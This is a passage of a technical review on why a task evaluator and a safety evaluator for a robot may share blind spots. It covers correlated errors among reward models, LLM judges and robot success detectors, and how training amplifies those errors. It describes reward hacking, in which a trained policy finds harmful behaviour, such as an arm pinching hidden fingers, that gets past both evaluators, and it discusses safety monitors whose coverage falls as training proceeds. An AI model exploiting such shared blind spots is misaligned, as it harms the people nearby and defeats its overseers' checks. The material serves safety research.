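Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure of Spencer and colleagues' method on the highway to an over-optimistic estimate of danger. The other two settings count less against that method, because treating the instructor's silence as approval did no worse there than ignoring it. The new method also learned from extra recordings of unsupervised driving in which the software labelled the crashes. Without those recordings, its highway failure rate was 50%, still well below the rates of the other methods.

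In a further experiment, Zhu and colleagues isolated the effect of delay by using HG-DAgger to train a simulated walking robot on equally large sets of takeovers by a program. The robot earned an average reward of 3,343 when trained on takeovers with long delays, compared with 4,165 when the delays were short. Late corrections taught the robot to recover from serious trouble but gave it fewer examples of how to avoid it.

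Grading the delay works only if the expert eventually notices the problem. An operator who never learns of the pinch can't report a delay, so the run remains an example of safe behaviour.

### Separate sessions, separate raters and other kinds of feedback

Ito and Kashima's experiment is the closest test of separate rating sessions. Ratings of different criteria were less alike when collected separately than when given together. They caution that this doesn't remove the bias completely, because a worker asked about one criterion may still judge by an overall impression. The experiment didn't test separate raters either, since 169 of the 549 people who rated reviews took part in single-criterion tasks for more than one criterion.

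None of the studies discussed here had separate groups judge the task and the danger on the same robot runs and then compared the groups' mistakes. Separate raters should at least prevent one person's lapse or overall impression from affecting both labels. They wouldn't help if both groups watched the same recording with a blocked view, or if neither group knew about hot glass.

There is slightly more evidence on changing the kind of feedback. In the traffic experiments, Zhu and colleagues collected at least as many human comparisons as takeovers, yet the policies trained on takeovers with graded delays failed less often. But the experiment measured how the car drove afterwards and didn't record which dangers people noticed under each format.

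Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, compared more formats, including approvals, corrections, rankings and demonstrations, for teaching a robot a penalty for unsafe side effects. Corrections reduced the side effects with less feedback than the other formats, and approvals or rankings worked better combined with corrections than alone. But the feedback came from a program, and they assumed it was accurate, so the comparison can't show which format makes people overlook less.

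The formats can also introduce mistakes. In Anand and Saisubramanian's ranking format, the person chooses the safer of two actions, and the robot records the chosen one as acceptable even if both are unsafe. If the person had to choose between the arm passing a knife close to the diner's face or hand, the robot would record one of those movements as acceptable in the safety data. With the approval format, the person could reject both.

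## Do shared data and base models create the same blind spots?

The safety and task evaluators may miss the same harm if engineers fine-tune both from one base model, because both start with the same way of processing images. This can happen even if two instructors label the task and the danger separately and neither makes a mistake.

Robot evaluators are often vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. A part called the vision encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, and the rest of the model works from those numbers. Write $E$ for the encoder and $g$ for everything after it, so that an evaluator gives image $x$ the score $g(E(x))$. If a picture of trapped fingers and a picture of a clean placement produce the same numbers, then

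$$E(x_1)=E(x_2)\quad\Rightarrow\quad g(E(x_1))=g(E(x_2))$$

for every possible $g$. A task evaluator and a safety evaluator with this encoder must each give the two pictures equal scores, and correct labels can't change that. Fine-tuning could alter the encoder itself, but engineers sometimes leave it fixed. The developer of *RoboJev*, for instance, adjusted only the language part of the model.

Encoders can also give two different scenes nearly the same numbers. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched two large image collections for such pairs, using CLIP, an OpenAI encoder that many vision-language models contained at the time. A pair qualified if its similarity was above 0.95 according to CLIP but below 0.6 according to DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, where identical images would score 1. Such a pair makes a shared blind spot likely but doesn't prove one, because later layers might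 still pick up the small remaining difference. The missing detail is in the picture, unlike a spill hidden behind a jug, and DINOv2 separates the two images, so an evaluator with a different encoder might catch the harm.

### Reward models that differ only by chance

The most careful measurements of how much a shared base matters come from language models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. They pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They changed only the random seed, which set the network's starting values and the sample of web text it read. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned every network five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful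 assistant, and writing news summaries that the source article supports.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on examples like their training data. The largest ones agreed with people's choice between Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. The differences appeared when one reward model chose the best of many candidate summaries and the others scored its choice. The table gives the results for the largest models.

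| Reward model that scores the choice | Average score, 1 candidate | Average score, best of 64 | Would have chosen the same summary from 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that chose | 0.67 | 2.88 | Always |
| Another with the same pretraining | 0.67 | 2.63 | 43% |
| Another with different pretraining | 0.67 | 2.35 | 26% |

The model that made the choice rated its own choice 0.53 points higher than models with different pretraining did. Models with the same pretraining rated it only 0.25 points lower than the chooser did, less than half that gap. All the models had learned from the same human comparisons, so the extra agreement came from the shared pretraining. The two evaluators in Safe RLHF learned from different rankings, but both started from LLaMA-7B, so they may also have tended to miss each other's mistakes.

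Eisenstein and colleagues then averaged the scores of five reward models and used the average to choose one of 64 summaries. The chosen summary counted as a win if it scored higher than an ordinary summary from the same language model. Chosen summaries won 90% of the time when the five models had different pretraining, 87.3% when the models differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% when a single model was used. Different pretraining therefore removed about a third of a single model's losses, and different fine-tuning removed about a seventh.

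A larger reward model determined the wins. It was trained on the same human comparisons, so it may have shared some of the errors it was supposed to detect. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the test with PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on those comparisons. PaLM 2 also ranked the groups with different pretraining highest for Reddit summaries. For the assistant's answers, both kinds of group beat single models, but the difference between the groups was too small to distinguish from chance.

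### The errors that survived

Some errors remained even when the reward models had different pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models to earn high scores from single reward models and from groups of five, then looked for output patterns that were rare in the human-labelled data. About 8% of the assistant answers in that data were lists. The share rose to about 50% after training on the group's average score, and also after training on any one of three of its five members. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

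Averaging reward models can't remove a preference that most of them share. The human labels partly explain the preference for longer Reddit summaries, because people had slightly favoured longer ones and the reward models extended that preference far beyond the lengths they had seen. The preference for lists is harder to explain, because lists were equally common among the answers people preferred and the ones they rejected. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction when an output is very unlike their training examples. All five networks had the same architecture and were pretrained on text from the same source, which may be why different seeds didn't prevent this.

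Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reached a more favourable conclusion with reward models that had less variety. Their five models came from one pretrained network, learned from identical data and differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Besides averaging the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$, Coste and colleagues tried taking the lowest one, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement:

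$$R=\bar r-\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

If one of five models gives an answer a 4 and the other four give it a 1, the average is 1.6, the lowest score is 1, and the penalised score with $\lambda=0.5$ is 0.88. If all five give it a 4, all three scores are 4, even if the answer deserves a lower score.

Coste and colleagues tested for overoptimisation, in which the learned score keeps rising while the true quality falls. When the reward models chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, both cautious rules prevented it. The groups also chose better answers than single models did, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. When Coste and colleagues trained the language model itself, the cautious rules fully prevented overoptimisation only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the model's original behaviour.

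The scoring rules probably don't explain why the two papers disagree, because Eisenstein and colleagues tried similar ones and found little difference between them. The labels are a better explanation. Coste and colleagues replaced human annotators with a larger reward model, which they used both to label the training data and to measure true quality. If that model gave lists higher scores, a preference for lists that all five reward models had learned from it could not count as an error. The wrong labels were random flips, which don't teach a consistent false rule the way annotators' systematic mistakes can.

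Errors from the shared pretrained network would still have counted, since they would have made the five models disagree with the model that labelled the data. The result is therefore weak evidence that a common base does limited damage when the labels are consistent. It is weak because shared errors can keep true quality below what was possible without making it fall.

### Models from different companies

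Eisenstein and colleagues varied only the random seed, but models built by different companies also make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one dataset, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. On another dataset, the figures were 42% and 13%.

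Random guessing is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. The measure also doesn't carry over directly to evaluators that only approve or reject, because two such evaluators that are both wrong about a run must have given the same verdict. The relevant measure for them is how often they are both wrong about the same run.

Kim and colleagues also found that, on the dataset with 349 models, pairs from the same company agreed in their errors 6.6 percentage points more, and pairs with the same architecture 7.6 points more. On the smaller dataset of 71 models, pairs from the same company agreed only 2 points more, while pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more. Improving both evaluators may therefore make their remaining errors more alike, even if the evaluators come from different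 companies.

Public information about where models came from isn't always enough to show which ones are closely related. Two models from Meta gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, which is unsurprising because one builds on the other. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, but Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

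The same overlap can also distort test results. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, they overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because mistakes that matched the key were counted as correct. The effect was often larger for models from the same company as the one that supplied the key. If engineers tested a safety evaluator against a related AI model's verdicts instead of actual outcomes, some of the evaluator's misses could be counted as correct approvals.

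Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured whether models are wrong on the same items, which is closer to the question for two evaluators. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority verdict of 100 people served as the correct answer. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth is

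$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Ghanem and Al-Bander based their estimate of common-cause failures in AI reviewers on this finding. Adding more judges with the same average correlation would never raise the equivalent number above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, although we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%, so the other eight judges added almost nothing to accuracy. On two other datasets, the best member did better than the panel.

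Choosing judges from different families hardly helped. The average correlation was 0.389 between judges from different families and about 0.44 between judges from the same family, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation. On RewardBench, where the judges chose the better of two chatbot answers, nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent votes, so the result isn't limited to questions about sentence meaning.

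Kohli sorted the items by how much people disagreed about them and found that this measure of difficulty explained only 6.8% of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent judges. But an item that people find easy may be hard for language models, so much of the remaining correlation could still come from difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's sense.

Kohli's panel included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which their makers have since replaced. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but the link Kim and colleagues found between accuracy and agreement gives no reason to expect the remaining mistakes to be more independent. If a task evaluator and a safety evaluator each missed 5% of harmful runs and their misses had a correlation of 0.391, both would miss the same run about 2.1% of the time, compared with 0.25% if their misses were independent.

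### Shared data with different algorithms

The models in these studies have too much in common to show which shared ingredient contributes most to correlated errors. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) used smaller models, so they could hold the data fixed and vary the algorithm. They trained several kinds of classifier on the same 2,000 photographs of common objects. Errors were highly correlated between two convolutional networks (which scan an image for local patterns), between two simpler neural networks, and between two methods based on decision trees. The convolutional networks' errors were only weakly correlated with those of the other classifiers.

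Shared training data therefore didn't force the classifiers to fail together. Li and colleagues found more widespread correlations among the language models they fine-tuned on the same financial news, which they attribute to the similar architecture of all such models. If they are right, current large models vary less than a designer choosing two evaluators might expect from the number of brands.

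Small changes to the input did little to make models' errors independent when the most informative part stayed the same. Li and colleagues trained eight models to predict house prices in California, leaving out a different variable each time. The errors of all eight were moderately to strongly correlated. The correlations were strongest among four models that lost minor variables, such as the age of the houses, but kept location and income, the best predictors of price. Similarly, taking the gripper's force reading away from one of our evaluators might not change its errors much if both still rely mainly on the table camera.

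### Tests on robot success detectors

The closest test for robots is *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), in which 13 vision-language models judged whether each of 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources had succeeded. The best detector had an average balanced accuracy of 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the mean of a detector's accuracy on successful attempts and its accuracy on failed ones.

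Navasardyan and colleagues compared two detectors' errors by dividing the number of attempts that both got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. This ratio averaged 0.28 over all pairs, and they concluded that the detectors mostly fail on different attempts. But the average needs to be compared with the ratio expected from independent detectors. If two independent detectors were each wrong on 25% of attempts, both would be wrong on 6.25% and at least one on 43.75%, a ratio of 0.14.

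The two best detectors, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-4-31B, had a ratio of 0.27. Given their error rates of about 26% and 24%, both were wrong on roughly 10.6% of attempts, compared with 6.2% if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors is about 0.23, which is lower than among Kohli's judges but still enough to raise the number of joint errors by 70%.

Adding a third detector did little. A majority vote of the three strongest scored 78%, compared with 76% for the best one alone in that comparison. All three were apparently wrong on 134 attempts, about three times as many as their separate error rates would predict if they were independent. (The paper says "any of" the three, but that can't be right when each was wrong on several hundred.)

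These detectors don't give a clean measure of the effect of a shared base model. RoboReward-8B, the task evaluator that Lee and colleagues built, and ViFailback-8B both started from the same model in Alibaba's Qwen series. Their overlap was 0.59, well above the average. But RoboReward-8B had an overlap of 0.54 with RoboFAC-7B, which started from an older Qwen model. The highest overlap of any pair, 0.82, was between ViFailback-8B and RoboFAC-7B, which labeled almost every run a failure and so were wrong about nearly the same successes. Those errors are false alarms. A detector that rejects everything never misses a bad run, so this kind of overlap doesn't measure how often two detectors miss the same failures.

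The attempts that most detectors misjudged are more informative. The detectors did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but poorly when it depended on whether two things were touching. On tasks that involved assembling small parts, none had a balanced accuracy above 60%, and the majority vote reached only 55%. Each detector is wrong so often on these tasks that joint errors would be common even if the errors were uncorrelated. Both of our evaluators also need to judge contact, since the same few pixels may show whether a plate is resting in the tub or on someone's fingers.

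Extra camera views didn't always help. In one attempt to pick up grapes, the gripper never closed. From one camera the grapes seemed to be in its jaws, but two others showed them still on the table. Gemma received all three views and answered that the attempt had succeeded. Navasardyan and colleagues read its written reasoning on this and other errors and found that it often mentioned an uncertainty and then assumed success. If two evaluators inherited that tendency from one base model, both might approve unclear runs. However, the researchers inspected only a small share of the errors, and none of the questions concerned danger.

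Lee and colleagues found similar mistakes in Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robot data. It gave full marks to an attempt in which the robot was still holding the toy monkey above the towel, and only 2 out of 5 to one in which the robot had opened the drawer as instructed. People could easily spot both errors.

More recent models still have trouble with unfamiliar settings. In October 2026, *RoboJev* compared several models on a type of robot arm that was in the RoboJev model's training data and on recordings from laboratories that were not. RoboJev, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had balanced accuracies of 92% to 95% on the familiar arm, but 74% to 79% on the other recordings. The paper doesn't report how often the models were wrong together, but all four did worse on the recordings from other laboratories. A setting that is harder for every evaluator raises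 the joint error rate in the way Eckhardt and Lee described.

RoboJev's training also shows how models can share errors without sharing a base model. About a fifth of its training recordings had labels from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The developer kept these labels only if both models were confident and agreed. The paper warns that this filter may miss errors the two models share. Kohli's unanimous but mistaken judges suggest the warning is justified. If engineers used one AI model to label training data for both the task and safety evaluators, both could pick up its blind spots even if they had different base models.

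### When the evaluators answer different questions

All the joint errors counted so far come from models that answered the same question. A task evaluator and a safety evaluator both need to know what happened in a run, but they judge it by different criteria, so they are likely to share only some of their errors.

Suppose the arm releases a glass on the rim of the tub, and the glass rolls off into the diner's lap. If the shared encoder represents a glass on the rim almost exactly like one inside the tub, and the fall happens out of view, both evaluators will probably miss the harm. Errors about the criterion can differ between the evaluators. The task evaluator may have learned to approve any run that ends with an open gripper above the tub, while the safety evaluator may have learned to treat slow movements as safe. Each rule will sometimes fail, but both evaluators will approve a bad run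 only if the arm moves slowly and ends with its gripper open above the tub.

The joint miss rate depends largely on the balance between these two kinds of error, because shared misperception acts like the common cause in the beta-factor model. Suppose each evaluator misses 5% of harmful runs, and the misses that don't come from shared misperception are independent. About 1.2% of harmful runs then get past both evaluators if misperception accounts for 1 of those 5 percentage points, and about 4% do if it accounts for 4. Better task or safety labels would reduce the separate misses, but the shared ones would remain unless the training also improved what the evaluators perceive.

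Eisenstein and colleagues' results offer some support for this distinction. Their reward models for Reddit summaries and for news summaries were trained from the same pretrained networks. The Reddit models judged overall quality and favoured summaries that were too long, while the news models judged factual support and favoured summaries that were too short. The criterion decided the direction of the bias despite the shared pretraining. But the two sets of models also learned from different data, and nobody had them score the same summaries, so the experiment can't show how often they would have approved the same bad one.

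Li and colleagues tested models that share a base but learn different tasks from different data, the combination most like a task and safety evaluator pair. They fine-tuned various base models on four image datasets, including handwritten digits and satellite photographs, and compared their error rates. A base model that did badly on one dataset tended to do badly on the others. The same was true of language models on three datasets about sentiment and emotion, but the link was weaker for sorting news articles by topic, a less similar task.

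However, these are correlations between average error rates, not between errors on the same input. Suppose one base model gives a task evaluator and a safety evaluator miss rates of 2% and 4%, another gives 5% and 7%, and a third gives 8% and 10%. The two rates are perfectly correlated across the base models, but the two evaluators built on any one base model could still miss entirely different runs. A poor base model would make both evaluators less accurate, but it would make them fail together only if they had trouble with the same scenes.

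## Does training a robot against both evaluators find their shared errors?

An evaluator's miss rate is measured on a fixed set of runs, but a robot in training keeps changing its behaviour in response to its scores. If a harmful behaviour scores well with both evaluators, training can make it more common. A mistake that both evaluators made on one harmful run in 400 during testing may then occur regularly. Researchers call it "reward hacking" when a policy earns a high score by exploiting evaluator errors instead of behaving well.

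### How a harmful behaviour survives

Suppose the arm at our table finds three faster ways of clearing a plate, all harmful. In some runs it throws the plate, which shatters beside the diner's feet. The safety evaluator misses the danger because nothing touched the diner, but the task evaluator gives a 1 because the plate isn't in the tub. In other runs the arm drags the plate and tips a glass into the diner's lap. The task evaluator gives a 5 because the table looks clear, but the safety evaluator detects the spill, and the penalty cancels the gain. In the remaining runs the arm lowers the plate onto the diner's fingers, which are hidden behind its elbow, and both evaluators approve.

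Each round of training makes high-scoring behaviour slightly more likely and low-scoring behaviour less so. Throwing and dragging eventually disappear. Pinching becomes more common if it saves time, even though nobody designed it and the robot has no model of what the evaluators can detect.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, use a formula for the common case in which the trainer also penalises departures from the starting policy. At the optimum, the new frequency of a run $\tau$ is

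$$\pi_\beta(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0(\tau)$ is its old frequency, $r(\tau)$ its score and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. With two evaluators, $r$ would be the task score minus $\eta$ times the cost. If $\beta$ is 1, a run that scores 2.3 points more than another becomes ten times as common relative to it.

### One hundred harmful candidates

Suppose the arm tries 100 harmful behaviours, and each gets past both evaluators with probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets past is

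$$1-(1-q)^{100}.$$

If two independent evaluators have a joint miss rate of 0.25%, the chance that at least one of 100 candidates gets past both is 22%. At the 1.69% rate from the blocked-camera example, it is 82%. For a single evaluator that misses 5%, it is 99.4%. Independent errors therefore help a great deal, but the benefit shrinks as the search gets longer. With 1,000 candidates, the 22% chance rises to 92%.

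A hundred harmful candidates is a small number for a training run. Each of the main runs in *CriticHack* used 5,040 attempts, so it would include about that many if one attempt in 50 were harmful.

The calculation assumes that the candidates are independent draws, but a robot's successive attempts are often variations on one movement. If the 100 candidates were ten movements with ten variations each, and every variation of a movement got the same verdicts, the 82% would fall to 16%. However, a movement that got past both evaluators would do so ten times, which would give training more to reinforce. The calculation also assumes that $q$ stays the same throughout training.

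A harmful behaviour can take over only if it gets past the evaluators and outscores the safe alternatives. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) analyse this competition in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. In their set-up, a system draws $N$ candidates, discards those that a learned safety filter rejects, and keeps the remaining candidate with the highest learned reward. The candidates can be a chatbot's answers or a robot's complete planned movements.

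Suppose 1% of candidates are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe candidate. The system then makes an unsafe choice at least 63% of the time with 100 candidates and 99% of the time with 500. If the accepted unsafe candidates had the same spread of scores as the safe ones, drawing more candidates would not favour them. The high scores may be correct, since a dangerous shortcut may finish the task sooner.

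Good average accuracy doesn't prevent a search from finding shared errors. Wachi and colleagues construct cases in which the filter and the reward model both have arbitrarily small average errors, yet a large enough search almost always ends in an unsafe choice. If one candidate in 1,000 is unsafe but passes the filter and gets the top reward score, a search of about 3,000 candidates has a 95% chance of including at least one.

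A less aggressive search limits how much selection can increase the share of unsafe choices. If the system chose at random from the better-scoring half of the accepted candidates, an unsafe share of 1% could at most double, however many candidates it drew. But the original 1% would remain among the accepted candidates, because changing how the system chooses among them doesn't correct the filter's mistakes.

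### Why a test before training can mislead

Suppose the untrained policy produces 100,000 harmful runs, and two independent evaluators each miss 5% of them. Both evaluators miss the same 250 runs. Training then multiplies the frequency of runs that both evaluators approve by ten.

Training makes a run rarer if either evaluator objects to it, but how much rarer depends on how the trainer combines the scores. If the trainer subtracts the cost from the task score, one objection might make a run ten times rarer than an approved one, and two objections a hundred times rarer (these numbers are only illustrative). If a run earns a reward only when both evaluators approve, one objection makes it as rare as two would.

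| Harmful runs | Before training | After training, scores added | After training, both must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both evaluators miss | 250 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Only the task evaluator misses | 4,750 | 4,750 | 475 |
| Only the safety evaluator misses | 4,750 | 4,750 | 475 |
| Neither misses | 90,250 | 9,025 | 9,025 |
| Total | 100,000 | 21,025 | 12,475 |
| Each evaluator's miss rate | 5% | 34% | 24% |
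| Joint miss rate | 0.25% | 12% | 20% |
| Joint miss rate if independent | 0.25% | 12% | 5.7% |

Training makes the robot safer by one measure, since the total number of harmful runs falls by 79% or 88%, depending on how the trainer combines the evaluators. But ten times as many harmful runs now get past both evaluators. When both must approve, their errors are no longer independent, with the correlation rising from zero to 0.79. When the trainer adds the scores, the errors remain independent, but each evaluator misses so many of the remaining harms that the joint miss rate is still 48 times what the designer measured. In both cases, training has changed which runs the evaluators judge, but not the evaluators themselves.

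Training can also produce behaviour that wasn't in the test set. For example, the chatbots that Eisenstein and colleagues trained began to answer in lists. Two evaluators may fail independently on ordinary clearing runs but both approve of an arm that works with its elbow in front of the camera, because nobody had recorded such runs.

### A robot that opened the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues show this kind of selection on a robot, though only with task evaluators. They told a simulated arm to open a cabinet's middle drawer and trained it to earn a high score from Robometer, the task evaluator that Liang and colleagues built. The arm's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, while the share of runs in which it opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When they based the reward on the simulator's record of the middle drawer, success rose by 13.9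 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

The results were similar on a real arm. Wrong-drawer failures made up 8.3% of 120 trials before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer's scores, and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, because in most failures the arm achieved very little. It scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all runs 0.32. Training favours runs that score higher than the ones they can replace, so it replaced aimless failures with both successes and wrong-drawer failures.

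RoboReward-8B gave successes and wrong-drawer failures the same average score of 0.95, and training on its scores raised wrong-drawer failures by 11.6 points. Pairing these two evaluators would therefore have given little protection against this failure, even though different groups built them.

A second evaluator helped when it could detect the failure. In another drawer experiment, Luo, Xu and colleagues multiplied Robometer's score by that of a small classifier trained on the simulator's labels. Wrong-drawer failures rose by 3.8 points with Robometer alone but fell by 0.6 points with the combined score, and the gain in success grew from 8.4 to 15.5 points. The classifier did just as well without Robometer, so the benefit came from scoring runs more accurately, not from having two scores. Its training data also included runs by policies already trained on learned rewards, and so contained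 examples of the behaviour such training produces.

Training doesn't amplify every error. In another task, the arm had to stack a red cube, with a similar cube beside it as a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from one of the two positions. When the decoy stood in the favoured position, training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%. When the cubes swapped places, training reduced them from 18% to zero. The evaluator had the same bias in both cases, but in the second it happened to favour the red cube.

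### What averaging and agreement can't reveal

Designers sometimes hope that combining evaluators will cancel their mistakes. Afrin and Shihab work out how much of the error remains when a system searches for a high average score. In Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, each of $J$ evaluators gives a candidate its true quality plus an error. If the error consists of a part $c$ that all the evaluators share and a separate part $u$ for each one, the variance of the average error is

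$$v=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}.$$

Adding evaluators shrinks the second term but does not change the first. If each evaluator's error has a variance of 1 and the errors have a correlation of 0.3, $v$ is 0.65 with two evaluators and never falls below 0.3, however many are added.

Now let the system choose the highest-scoring of $K$ candidates. Provided that very large errors are rare, in the way they are for a bell curve, the chosen candidate's average overrating is at most

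$$\sqrt{2v\ln K},$$

apart from an offset that is the same for every candidate and so doesn't affect the choice. For two evaluators with a correlation of 0.3, the limit is 2.4 with 100 candidates and 3.5 with 10,000. Independent errors would lower those limits to 2.1 and 3.0. The growth is slow, since a hundredfold increase in the search raises the limit by only 41%, but it never stops. This is a ceiling, and the actual overrating may be well below it.

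Engineers can't tell from the scores how large the shared error is. If both evaluators rate a candidate 5, its true quality may be 5, or it may be 1 with both evaluators 4 points too high. The scores and the disagreement between them are the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove that this holds in general, so engineers need outside evidence, such as what happened to the diner, to tell the cases apart. Disagreement measures only the separate errors, which averaging already reduces.

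In a test on 120 maths problems, choosing the best of 32 answers by the average score of five evaluators gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than choosing by one evaluator's score. The average also overrated the chosen answer less. The language model that wrote the answers solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt, so there were few correct answers to find. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average.

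The evaluators in this model all score the same quality, but a task evaluator and a safety evaluator score different ones, so their scores have no common true value. The trainer also subtracts the cost from the task score instead of averaging the two. This can make a shared blind spot worse, because a hidden pinch raises the task score and lowers the cost, and both errors increase the total. The argument about outside evidence still applies, because a task score of 5 and a 3% danger estimate could come from a clean placement or from a pinch that neither evaluator detected. The limit on overrating is less certain to apply, because it doesn't cover training in which the policy's behaviour and the evaluators' errors keep changing together.

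### Errors that do no harm

Some mistakes have almost no effect on training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies policy gradient methods, the usual way to train a policy on a score. In its simplest case, where outputs share no features, the push toward an output equals the output's current frequency times the amount by which its score exceeds the average.

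An error is therefore usually harmless if the mistaken score is still below average, because training still makes the behaviour less likely. An error also matters little if the policy rarely produces the behaviour. Suppose both evaluators overrate a harmful movement, scoring it 3 points above the average, but the arm makes it in only one run in 10,000. The push toward it is then 3 × 0.0001 = 0.0003. A safe movement that the arm makes in 20% of runs, with a score 0.5 above the average, gets a push of 0.1, more than 300 times as strong. However, the longer training lasts, the rarer a behaviour must be for the proof to apply, so an exploit that is negligible at first may not stay negligible.

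An evaluator's error can even help training. If a mediocre behaviour is common and scores fairly well, the policy may settle on it and take a very long time to find something better. Shang and colleagues ran a simulation in which the best output was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the others −1. When they wrongly scored the mediocre output −1, the policy moved straight to the best one. In our table-clearing example, an unfairly low score for clearing only the plates might push the arm to clear the glasses too.

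The 22% and 82% above count every joint miss, including those that wouldn't affect training, so they don't measure the chance that a robot will learn something harmful. It is hard to tell in advance which errors matter. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared ways of predicting which reward model would work best. An accuracy measure that didn't penalize probably harmless errors usually predicted this better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with the actual improvement stayed below 0.4. They didn't test robots, and their proofs concern a much simplified policy.

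Errors about danger also tend to be underestimates. Constrained training usually relies on a cost critic, a program that predicts how much cost will follow from an action. When the policy is over its cost budget, training pushes it toward the actions with the lowest predicted cost, which tend to be those whose cost the critic has underestimated. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 1, and each prediction is independently equally likely to be 0.5 too high or too low. The lower of the two predictions averages 0.75.

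*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared such predictions with the average cost of 1,000 runs. Two standard methods consistently predicted too little cost during training, which made dangerous but high-scoring actions look safe. Gao and colleagues reduced safety violations by storing past unsafe situations and adding cost to new ones that resembled them. Overestimating danger there can be useful because it keeps the robot away. But their method learns only from dangers that produced a recorded cost, so it wouldn't help with a pinch the safety evaluator missed.

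### A monitor that training never used

Joint failures can become more common even when the policy has never trained against the safeguard. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this with a simulated car driven by a neural network. A safety monitor, a component that watches a running system and can stop or override it, applied emergency braking. The monitor used a laser scanner that the driving network didn't have, and it followed programmed rules instead of learning.

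The researchers saved the driving network at five stages of training, C1 to C5, and tested each version on 2,400 trips. They recorded every crash that happened without the monitor, then replayed those trips and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before the crash. Coverage is the share of crashes that the monitor prevented, so the crash rate with the monitor is the rate without it multiplied by one minus the coverage.

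| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | C2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| Normal | C5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |
| Twice the vehicles | C2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.1725 |
| Twice the vehicles | C5 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.204 |

In normal traffic, the extra training from C2 to C5 removed 0.21 crashes per kilometre, but the monitor would have prevented about that many anyway, so the crash rate with the monitor stayed almost the same. With twice as many vehicles, C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 without the monitor but 18% more often with it. An engineer who assumed that the monitor's coverage was the same for C5 as for C2 would have underestimated C5's crash rate with the monitor by 39%, averaged over all four traffic settings.

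The monitor played no part in the driving network's training, so the network hadn't learned to exploit it. Terrosi and colleagues suggest that the network learned to handle many of the situations where the monitor had been useful, and that the remaining hazards were harder for the monitor too. Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict the same pattern if some hazards were hard for both the network and the monitor. The same thing could happen with a task evaluator and a safety evaluator if training first removed the obvious spills and left the ones behind the jug.

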